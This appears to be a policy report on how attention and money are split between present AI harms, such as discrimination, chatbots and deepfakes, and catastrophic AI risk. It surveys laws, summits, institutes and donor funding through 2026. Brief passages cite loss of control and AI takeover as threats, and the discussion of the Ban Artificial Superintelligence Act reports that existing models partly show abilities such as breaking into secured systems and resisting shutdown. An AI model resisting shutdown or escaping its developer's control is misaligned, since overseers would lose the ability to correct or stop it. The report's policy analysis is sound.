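# Near-Term and Long-Term AI Risk: Dividing Policy Attention and Funding

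## What do near-term and long-term AI risk mean, and how did they become rivals?

Artificial intelligence already harms some people, and more capable versions of it could do far worse. Suppose a legislature has money this year for one new AI office. The office could enforce rules against biased hiring software by auditing the tools employers use to rank applicants, hearing complaints, and fining vendors whose tools mark down women or older people. Or it could test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, before release to see whether they could help an amateur make a pathogen or escape their developer's control. The two jobs need different specialists, and both kinds are scarce. A foundation with a single grant budget faces much the same choice. The debate over near-term and long-term AI risk is mostly about which of these jobs should take priority, and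 by how much.

### The terms

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, unsafe chatbot advice and lost work. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) gives the example of an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables mass death or damage on a national or global scale. A pandemic that terrorists start with the help of an AI model would count. Existential risk, the most severe kind of catastrophic risk, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter might happen if AI systems took over the world's institutions and people could never take them back. Speakers often blur the two terms. Harris, for example, counted cyberattacks and bioweapons that endanger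 "the lives of millions" as existential threats, although humanity would survive the loss of millions of people. The difference matters because some arguments for putting catastrophe first apply only if the whole human future is at stake, while others apply whenever a great many people could die.

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do nearly all the work people now do at a computer, including scientific research, would probably qualify. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), describes as machines that reach or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and a useful one assigns probabilities across a range of years. For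 example, someone might put 20% on arrival before 2030, 40% on the 2030s, and 40% on later or never, and so see some chance that the risk is near and some chance that it is far.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" from the literature and found that writers were mixing up four different things, including the date of a problem and how advanced the AI behind it is. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today. But it defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, with far more advanced AI. Disinformation fits both definitions, because society already faces it and far more advanced AI would make it a much larger problem.

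Sorting AI risks by date alone is also misleading. Employers may still be using biased hiring software in 2050, and a catastrophic misuse of AI could happen next year. "Present harms" and "catastrophic risk" are better labels because they describe what people are worried about without specifying when it would happen. The same kind of event can fall under either label, depending on its scale. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts one hospital is a present harm, while one that shuts a country's hospitals for a month is a catastrophe.

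### From presentists and futurists to Bletchley

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, begins the history of the dispute in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned that an "ultraintelligent" machine could improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence. Good thought it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Early predictions of human-level machines failed, and the field went through a lean period known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems built for specific tasks, and talk of thinking machines became slightly embarrassing. Then deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, began to produce striking results, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*,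 a sober book about how machines far more intelligent than people might end human life.

Baum called the two sides that formed around this revival "futurists", who want attention to go to radically transformative AI, and "presentists", who want it to go to existing and near-term AI. Their exchanges in the mid-2010s already contained most of the later arguments. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that hand-wringing about superintelligence was a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were building into everyday algorithms. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention yet, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it could.

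That last exchange shows how easily the two sides talked past each other. Etzioni cited a survey of experts, few of whom expected superhuman AI soon. But as Prunkl and Whittlestone point out, Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem so early, which a survey about dates could not settle.

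Several academics tried to reconcile the two camps. Baum proposed a different dividing line, between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it for the good of society, and argued that presentists and futurists in the second group could work together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the far future have reason to care about today's policies and research collaborations, which could shape what happens much later. People who work on privacy or bias, in turn, could use the long-term camp's forecasting.

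These appeals did not prevent the disputes of 2023. In March, more than 2,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories feared that humanity might lose control of its civilisation, and they also worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs. They asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

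The letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days through Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but objected that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them (DAIR, 2023). They wrote that the hype steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed what they called the dangerous ideology of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

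The four critics overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it called for measures on synthetic media and liability. Their criticism of its main demand was stronger, because a pause on the largest training runs would not help a worker already dismissed by existing software.

The Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later, on 30 May. Its single sentence calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The organisers kept it short so that experts could voice the worry in public and see how many others shared it. More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind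 deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no policy, which made it easy to sign but left critics to guess what the signatories wanted.

The editors of *Nature* replied in late June under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes their two main complaints, that fearmongering about existential risk is not constructive and that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Price thought the editorial close to reckless because its writers never asked how unlikely an extinction-scale disaster would have to be before anyone could safely ignore it. The complaint about motives also settles little, since a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and many signatories of the May statement were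 academics with no AI company to protect. The editors and the earlier critics shared the distraction hypothesis, the testable claim that talk of existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms.

Governments entered the argument when the United Kingdom invited ministers, companies and researchers to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's guide to the summit's scope, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers chose two categories of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international processes and national policy, but said they did not mean to play these down.

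More than 100 organisations and experts protested against the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the signatories, who included international trade union confederations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They objected that the summit was a closed event with too much speculation about remote dangers, and that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little part in it. Their examples were people fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender according to their postcode. Harris made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day. She said that when an abusive partner threatens a woman with a deepfake, the danger feels existential to her, and that AI safety ought to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

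In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union affirmed the need to address fairness, bias and privacy, then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants disagreed about which risks to put first but noted that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms. The practical results leaned towards frontier risks. Governments and companies agreed on state-led testing of new frontier models, and countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI. The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute, though its remit ranged from bias to loss of control.

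### Who holds which view

Among the futurists, Baum found researchers who dream of building general intelligence and people, many of them philosophers or cosmologists, who value future lives as much as present ones. The presentists included most working AI researchers, who would rather study real systems than speculate, and scholars of discrimination such as Crawford. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of counting every person equally leads some people to fight racial bias and others to set it aside in favour of future generations.

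By 2023 the heads of several leading laboratories and some of the most cited computer scientists alive had joined the side concerned with catastrophic risk. Unions, human rights groups and researchers on bias and labour made up much of the other side. There are plenty of exceptions. For example, Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement.

Many people hold both views. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, called it crucial to address harms that people around the world already feel. That August, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for talking about present harms as well. In October, the Future of Life Institute joined the campaign group Encode Justice in a letter about both current and future harms. On the near-term side,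 the organisations that wrote to Sunak expected work on today's problems to lay foundations for managing later ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the summit to cover the full range of AI harms and wrote that this "need not be a zero-sum game".

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has since become a series, which still covers both current and future risks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in reviewing the evidence on general-purpose AI for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. (Prunkl had criticised the near/long vocabulary six years earlier.) They concluded that such systems "are already causing real-world harm" and that further advances may bring risks "that have not yet materialized" (quoted by ASIS International). A legislature that agrees both matter but has money for only one office still has to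 choose between them.

### Attention and money

The difficulty of that choice depends on which resource is scarce. Krakovna's *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) considers media attention, funding and talent separately, and reaches a different conclusion about attention than about funding or talent.

Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saw funding for the two fields as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Much of the money for work on advanced AI came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, who would have been unlikely to pay for work with no bearing on advanced systems. If donors had stopped giving to one cause, the other would not have received the money. She saw talent similarly, because someone who cares most about social justice will tend to study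 algorithmic bias whatever happens in the other field. Krakovna was reasoning from donors' and researchers' motives in 2018, when the field was very small, and offered no figures. But she was right that total funding can grow. In the London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to goals such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. A pledge like that need not come out of grants for catastrophic risk, though the foundations may have taken it from some other cause.

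Attention has less room to grow. A parliament sits for a limited number of days, a committee can hear only a few witnesses in a morning, and a front page has one lead story. Ministers cannot spend the same hour on both bioweapons and hiring software, and the Bletchley organisers had only two days. Krakovna saw a real conflict only over attention. Although worried about advanced AI, Krakovna suggested that journalists could give nearly all their coverage to today's systems, arguing that their writing about superintelligence was mostly alarmist and had done the subject more harm than good.

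The contrast between attention and money is not absolute. AI as a whole can win hearings and headlines from other subjects, and a frightening story about extinction might bring in legislators who would otherwise have ignored AI altogether, including hiring software. Any one foundation's budget is fixed in a given year, however fast total funding grows. Public money falls somewhere between, because a government can find more of it, but usually only after legislators have given some of their limited time to a bill.

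## Which AI harms have lawmakers and regulators acted on?

Legislatures usually pass rules on many AI harms rather than choosing between near-term and long-term risks, then postpone or weaken some of those rules. Since 2024, broad rules against discrimination by automated systems have been cut back the most. Rules on catastrophic risk have been cut back less, but they apply to only a few companies. Lawmakers have been most active on chatbots that harm their users and on sexual deepfakes, both present harms.

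### Europe's two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both near-term and long-term harms. One part covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. Companies that sell such software must examine their training data for bias, keep records of how the system works and ensure that a person can oversee it. Another part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

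Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that AI commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over AI. The European rules add large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so even the Act's provisions on the most powerful models cover some present harms.

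The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before that deadline and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to software for employment, education and credit, and from August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. According to the law firm CMS, the official reasons for the delay were that technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

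The Omnibus kept the Act's duties for model developers. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining those developers in August 2026. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office what Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls "significantly expanded supervisory powers".

The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so it was not a general retreat from addressing present harms. A company cannot find out whether its hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants from an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to one, and European privacy law restricts the use of that information.

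Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Calls for the ban grew after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Lawmakers approved the ban and brought it into effect within the year, while the anti-discrimination duties they had adopted in 2024 had still not taken effect.

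The EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes was not fully effective at first. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still reachable, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of reporting by Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

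### Colorado's retreat

The 2024 Colorado AI Act was the first broad law on AI discrimination passed by an American state. It covered systems that help make important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them, would have had a duty of care to prevent discrimination and would have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's likely impact.

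None of this took effect. The legislature first delayed the law to 30 June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law eliminates the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It relies instead on transparency, record-keeping and certain consumer rights. The old law would have required a lender with a biased scoring tool to look for the bias, while the new one mainly requires the lender to be open about using the tool. A rejected borrower can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but must first suspect discrimination and then prove it.

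Several pressures contributed to Colorado's retreat from its original AI law. Governor Polis had signed it "despite expressing 'reservations'", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). xAI then challenged the law in federal court, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a court order paused enforcement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to postpone AI rules of its own.

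Most other states did not follow the Colorado model. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection". Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, and in 2026 the state settled for a study of whether independent bodies could check AI systems. New York is the main exception. Its Senate passed a Colorado-style bill with independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, a lobby group for startups.

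Legislators were more willing to regulate specific kinds of automated decisions than automated decisions as a whole. In the first half of 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington enacted at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. Colorado itself now bars insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated group data, and requires a qualified person to make the final decision on any denial that an AI system recommends. These laws address cases similar to Harris's example of the man who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

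### State laws on catastrophic risk

California passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

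These developers must publish a plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California and New York share a definition of catastrophic risk. Broadly, it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 60 separate suicides over a year.

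Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit every year, but most of its law's duties do not take effect until 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law was fully in operation at the end of 2026.

The sponsors presented these laws as responses to current risks rather than precautions against a distant future. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, said that an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility had already happened. Two of the biggest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives,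 objected to the audits.

Frontier laws have succeeded only in part. California passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's final law is "narrower and less punitive" than the version its legislature first approved, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the New York and California model, leaving out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

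In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to that chamber's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

Both agendas lost their strictest provisions. Colorado's remaining rules for automated decisions, like the frontier-model laws that California and New York settled on, mostly require disclosure. The frontier laws are taking effect in roughly the form their sponsors finally agreed on, whereas Colorado's legislators repealed a law they had already passed.

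### Chatbots and deepfakes

Companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner, were the most active subject of state AI lawmaking in 2026, ahead of discrimination and catastrophic risk. Brennen counted more than 100 bills on these chatbots by 1 July, and they were the subject of 14 of the 109 AI laws that states had enacted. Over the same months, only one frontier safety bill, from Illinois, passed a legislature.

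State legislators turned to chatbots quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group that follows state legislation, found that 11.7% of the bills it tracked in 2025 concerned automated decisions and high-risk AI, 3.8% chatbots and 2.9% frontier models (*The State of State AI 2025*, 2025). By early 2026 it was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). The growth in chatbot bills mostly shows legislators moving from one present harm to another.

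Most of the new laws build on ones that California and New York passed in 2025. Operators must warn users that they are talking to a machine, and must address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Some states went much further. Oregon lets individuals sue, and Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, which Engine says include simulating human conversation or giving emotional support. Engine represents startups that would have to comply with the law, so it has reason to stress the broadest interpretation.

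Republicans and Democrats both supported these laws. Republicans had full control of eight of the 14 states that enacted them, and Democrats had full control of the other six. The parties disagreed about details, with Republicans favoring age checks and parental supervision more strongly.

Sexual deepfakes drew similar agreement. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and since May 2026 the law has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours. It addresses a present harm, and it was the only federal law in *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's review of AI laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies.

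White House policy may be part of the explanation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But the order said the federal government should not override state rules on child safety. Brennen suggests this exemption may have reduced the order's chilling effect in that area, but adds that child safety would probably have attracted plenty of attention anyway.

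### Washington's unfinished bills

In Congress, much of the argument has been about who may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 20 March 2026 the White House tried again to displace state rules, with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, which it had not done by December.

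The administration also tried to act without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would have federal rules override state laws like Colorado's original act where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

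The leading House bill on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The original text would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on developers in the areas it covers. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum and allowing stricter state laws to stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

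Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models already do some of these things to a degree, so a bill about superintelligence could affect products on sale now.

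The AI company Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico made public in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could not block a hiring tool for wrongly rejecting a million people, however large their losses, because discrimination is not one of the three listed causes.

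People who worry most about catastrophe were among the draft's harshest critics. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it offered little enforcement in exchange. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He did see one argument for weaker emergency powers, which is that a president with a grudge against an AI company could abuse strong ones. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the wording on state laws, and that the draft already left states free to protect children and apply their ordinary liability law.

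Bills in Congress also address present harms. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund to retrain workers, and other bills would make the operators of AI agents liable for hacking. None had passed by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump would still have to sign what they pass. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

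### Institutes and summits

Government institutes show a clearer move away from discrimination, though not simply towards long-term risks. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not work on freedom of speech or on bias, which was part of its remit at launch. The serious risks included help with chemical and biological weapons, but also the present harms of fraud and child sexual abuse.

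Four months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its priorities became cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. *Wired* had already reported in March 2025 that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners dropped references to AI safety and AI fairness and asked for work on "ideological bias". That phrase refers to political slant in a model's answers, which has little to do with whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

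Neither institute can fine a company or keep a model off the market. CAISI's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary, and Congress has never formally authorised the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That draft, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have established CAISI in law.

The international summits, by contrast, shifted their emphasis from safety toward investment, development and access. At Seoul in May 2024, six months after Bletchley, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Governments at the same meeting added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals. France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, devoted much of its program to investment, jobs and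 the public interest. Its closing statement promoted inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasized development and wider access to the technology.

Catastrophic risk was no longer the top item on the summit agenda within 15 months of the Bletchley summit. The unions and rights groups that had protested against Bletchley's narrow scope got a wider programme, but none of the summits produced binding rules on discrimination or any other subject.

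### Enforcement under older laws

Regulators can act on some AI harms without a law about AI. Every American state has an attorney general who can sue companies for deceiving or endangering consumers, and in 2026 several of them took action against chatbot companies. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

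Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June under the state's law against unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they put speed to market ahead of safety, ignored experts' warnings and released a product that encourages violence and self-harm while assuring users that it was safe. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena the same month on behalf of 42 states. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it already had protections in place. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law, but the suit and the investigation could change how it treats users long before any rule from Congress does.

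The federal government has also used older powers, citing national security. On 12 June, the day of the 42-state subpoena, restrictions under US export control law halted access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The government lifted them on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The administration opposed state frontier laws and the president dismissed talk of AI takeover, yet these restrictions were more drastic than anything done under a new US AI law.

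### The pattern and its exceptions

| Measure | Harm it targets | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Discrimination and errors in hiring, credit, education and similar uses | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Catastrophic risk, large-scale manipulation, rights violations | Yes | Have applied since August 2025 |
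| EU ban on nudification systems | Sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material | Yes | Applies since 2 December 2026; enforcement patchy |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination | Never took effect | Repealed and replaced |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Undisclosed automated decisions | Yes, once in effect | Due to start January 2027; lawsuit could delay it |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Yes | In force |
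| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Yes, once in effect | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Yes, once in effect | Signed; most duties start January 2028 |
| State companion-chatbot laws | Self-harm, sexual content involving minors, deception | Yes | 2 enacted in 2025, 14 more by July 2026; start dates vary |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Intimate images without consent | Yes | Removal duty applies since May 2026 |
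| White House framework of March 2026 | None directly; would limit state AI laws | No | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Catastrophic risk | No, a bill | Sponsor rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Existential and catastrophic risk | No, a bill | Introduced; not passed |
| Anthropic draft bill (US) | Catastrophic risk | No, a draft | Company revising it |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | Mainly security risks | No | Operating; bias no longer a priority |
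| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Harm to users, especially children | Only if a court or settlement makes it so | Pending |

The rules that advanced fastest dealt with harms that have an identifiable victim and that both parties condemn, such as faked nudes or chatbots encouraging teenagers to self-harm. Discrimination is harder to see, because a rejected applicant rarely learns what the software did, and American politicians disagree about what counts as discrimination. Whether a harm is happening now does not explain these results very well. Discrimination and chatbot harm both are, yet people lost their broadest protections against discrimination in the same year that states passed 14 laws on chatbot harm.

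The number of businesses that have to comply probably matters as well. Colorado's original law would have applied to lenders, employers, landlords and hospitals across the state. The frontier laws apply to a few very large developers, so a legislator who votes for one annoys far fewer local businesses. The two best known of these developers endorsed the Illinois bill.

Some cases do not fit this pattern. Utah's frontier bill died and New York's Senate passed a discrimination bill, the reverse of what happened in most places. The summits moved away from catastrophic risk, while the institutes moved towards it. In the United States, the measures that would do most to prevent catastrophe, such as a power to halt a dangerous model or a ban on superintelligence, were still proposals in December. By then, the EU had already banned one kind of present harm outright.

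The order of events is not enough to show that catastrophic risk displaced discrimination as a priority for lawmakers. Officials in Brussels blamed their delay on late standards and unprepared regulators, and Colorado's legislators were facing a lawsuit and federal pressure. The White House fought both Colorado's discrimination law and Utah's frontier bill because it wanted fewer state rules on AI.

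## Where has the money gone?

Private donors put far more money into catastrophic risk than into present harms. Thirteen funders of AI safety expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, while ten foundations concerned with AI's effects on work, schools and democracy have pledged $500 million over five years. Government money is harder to divide between the two. The US agency that enforces job discrimination law has more than 40 times the budget of CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, but it handles all workplace discrimination, whether or not software is involved.

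### Donors who worry about catastrophe

The $1.85 billion is the sum of the estimates, as of 1 November, in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants or jobs. Manifund runs a platform for charitable funding and is one of the smaller funders on the list.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Statements by its staff |
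| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
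| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplied 72% of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324 million for work on transformative AI, and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of that $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower 2025 figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (efforts to bring more people and organisations into the field).

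The $1 billion for 2026 is probably almost all for AI, although Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, a category that includes pandemics. Coefficient Giving reported in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to its AI work, and it listed biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. One of its grantmakers also put the year's AI grants at about $1 billion in a hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

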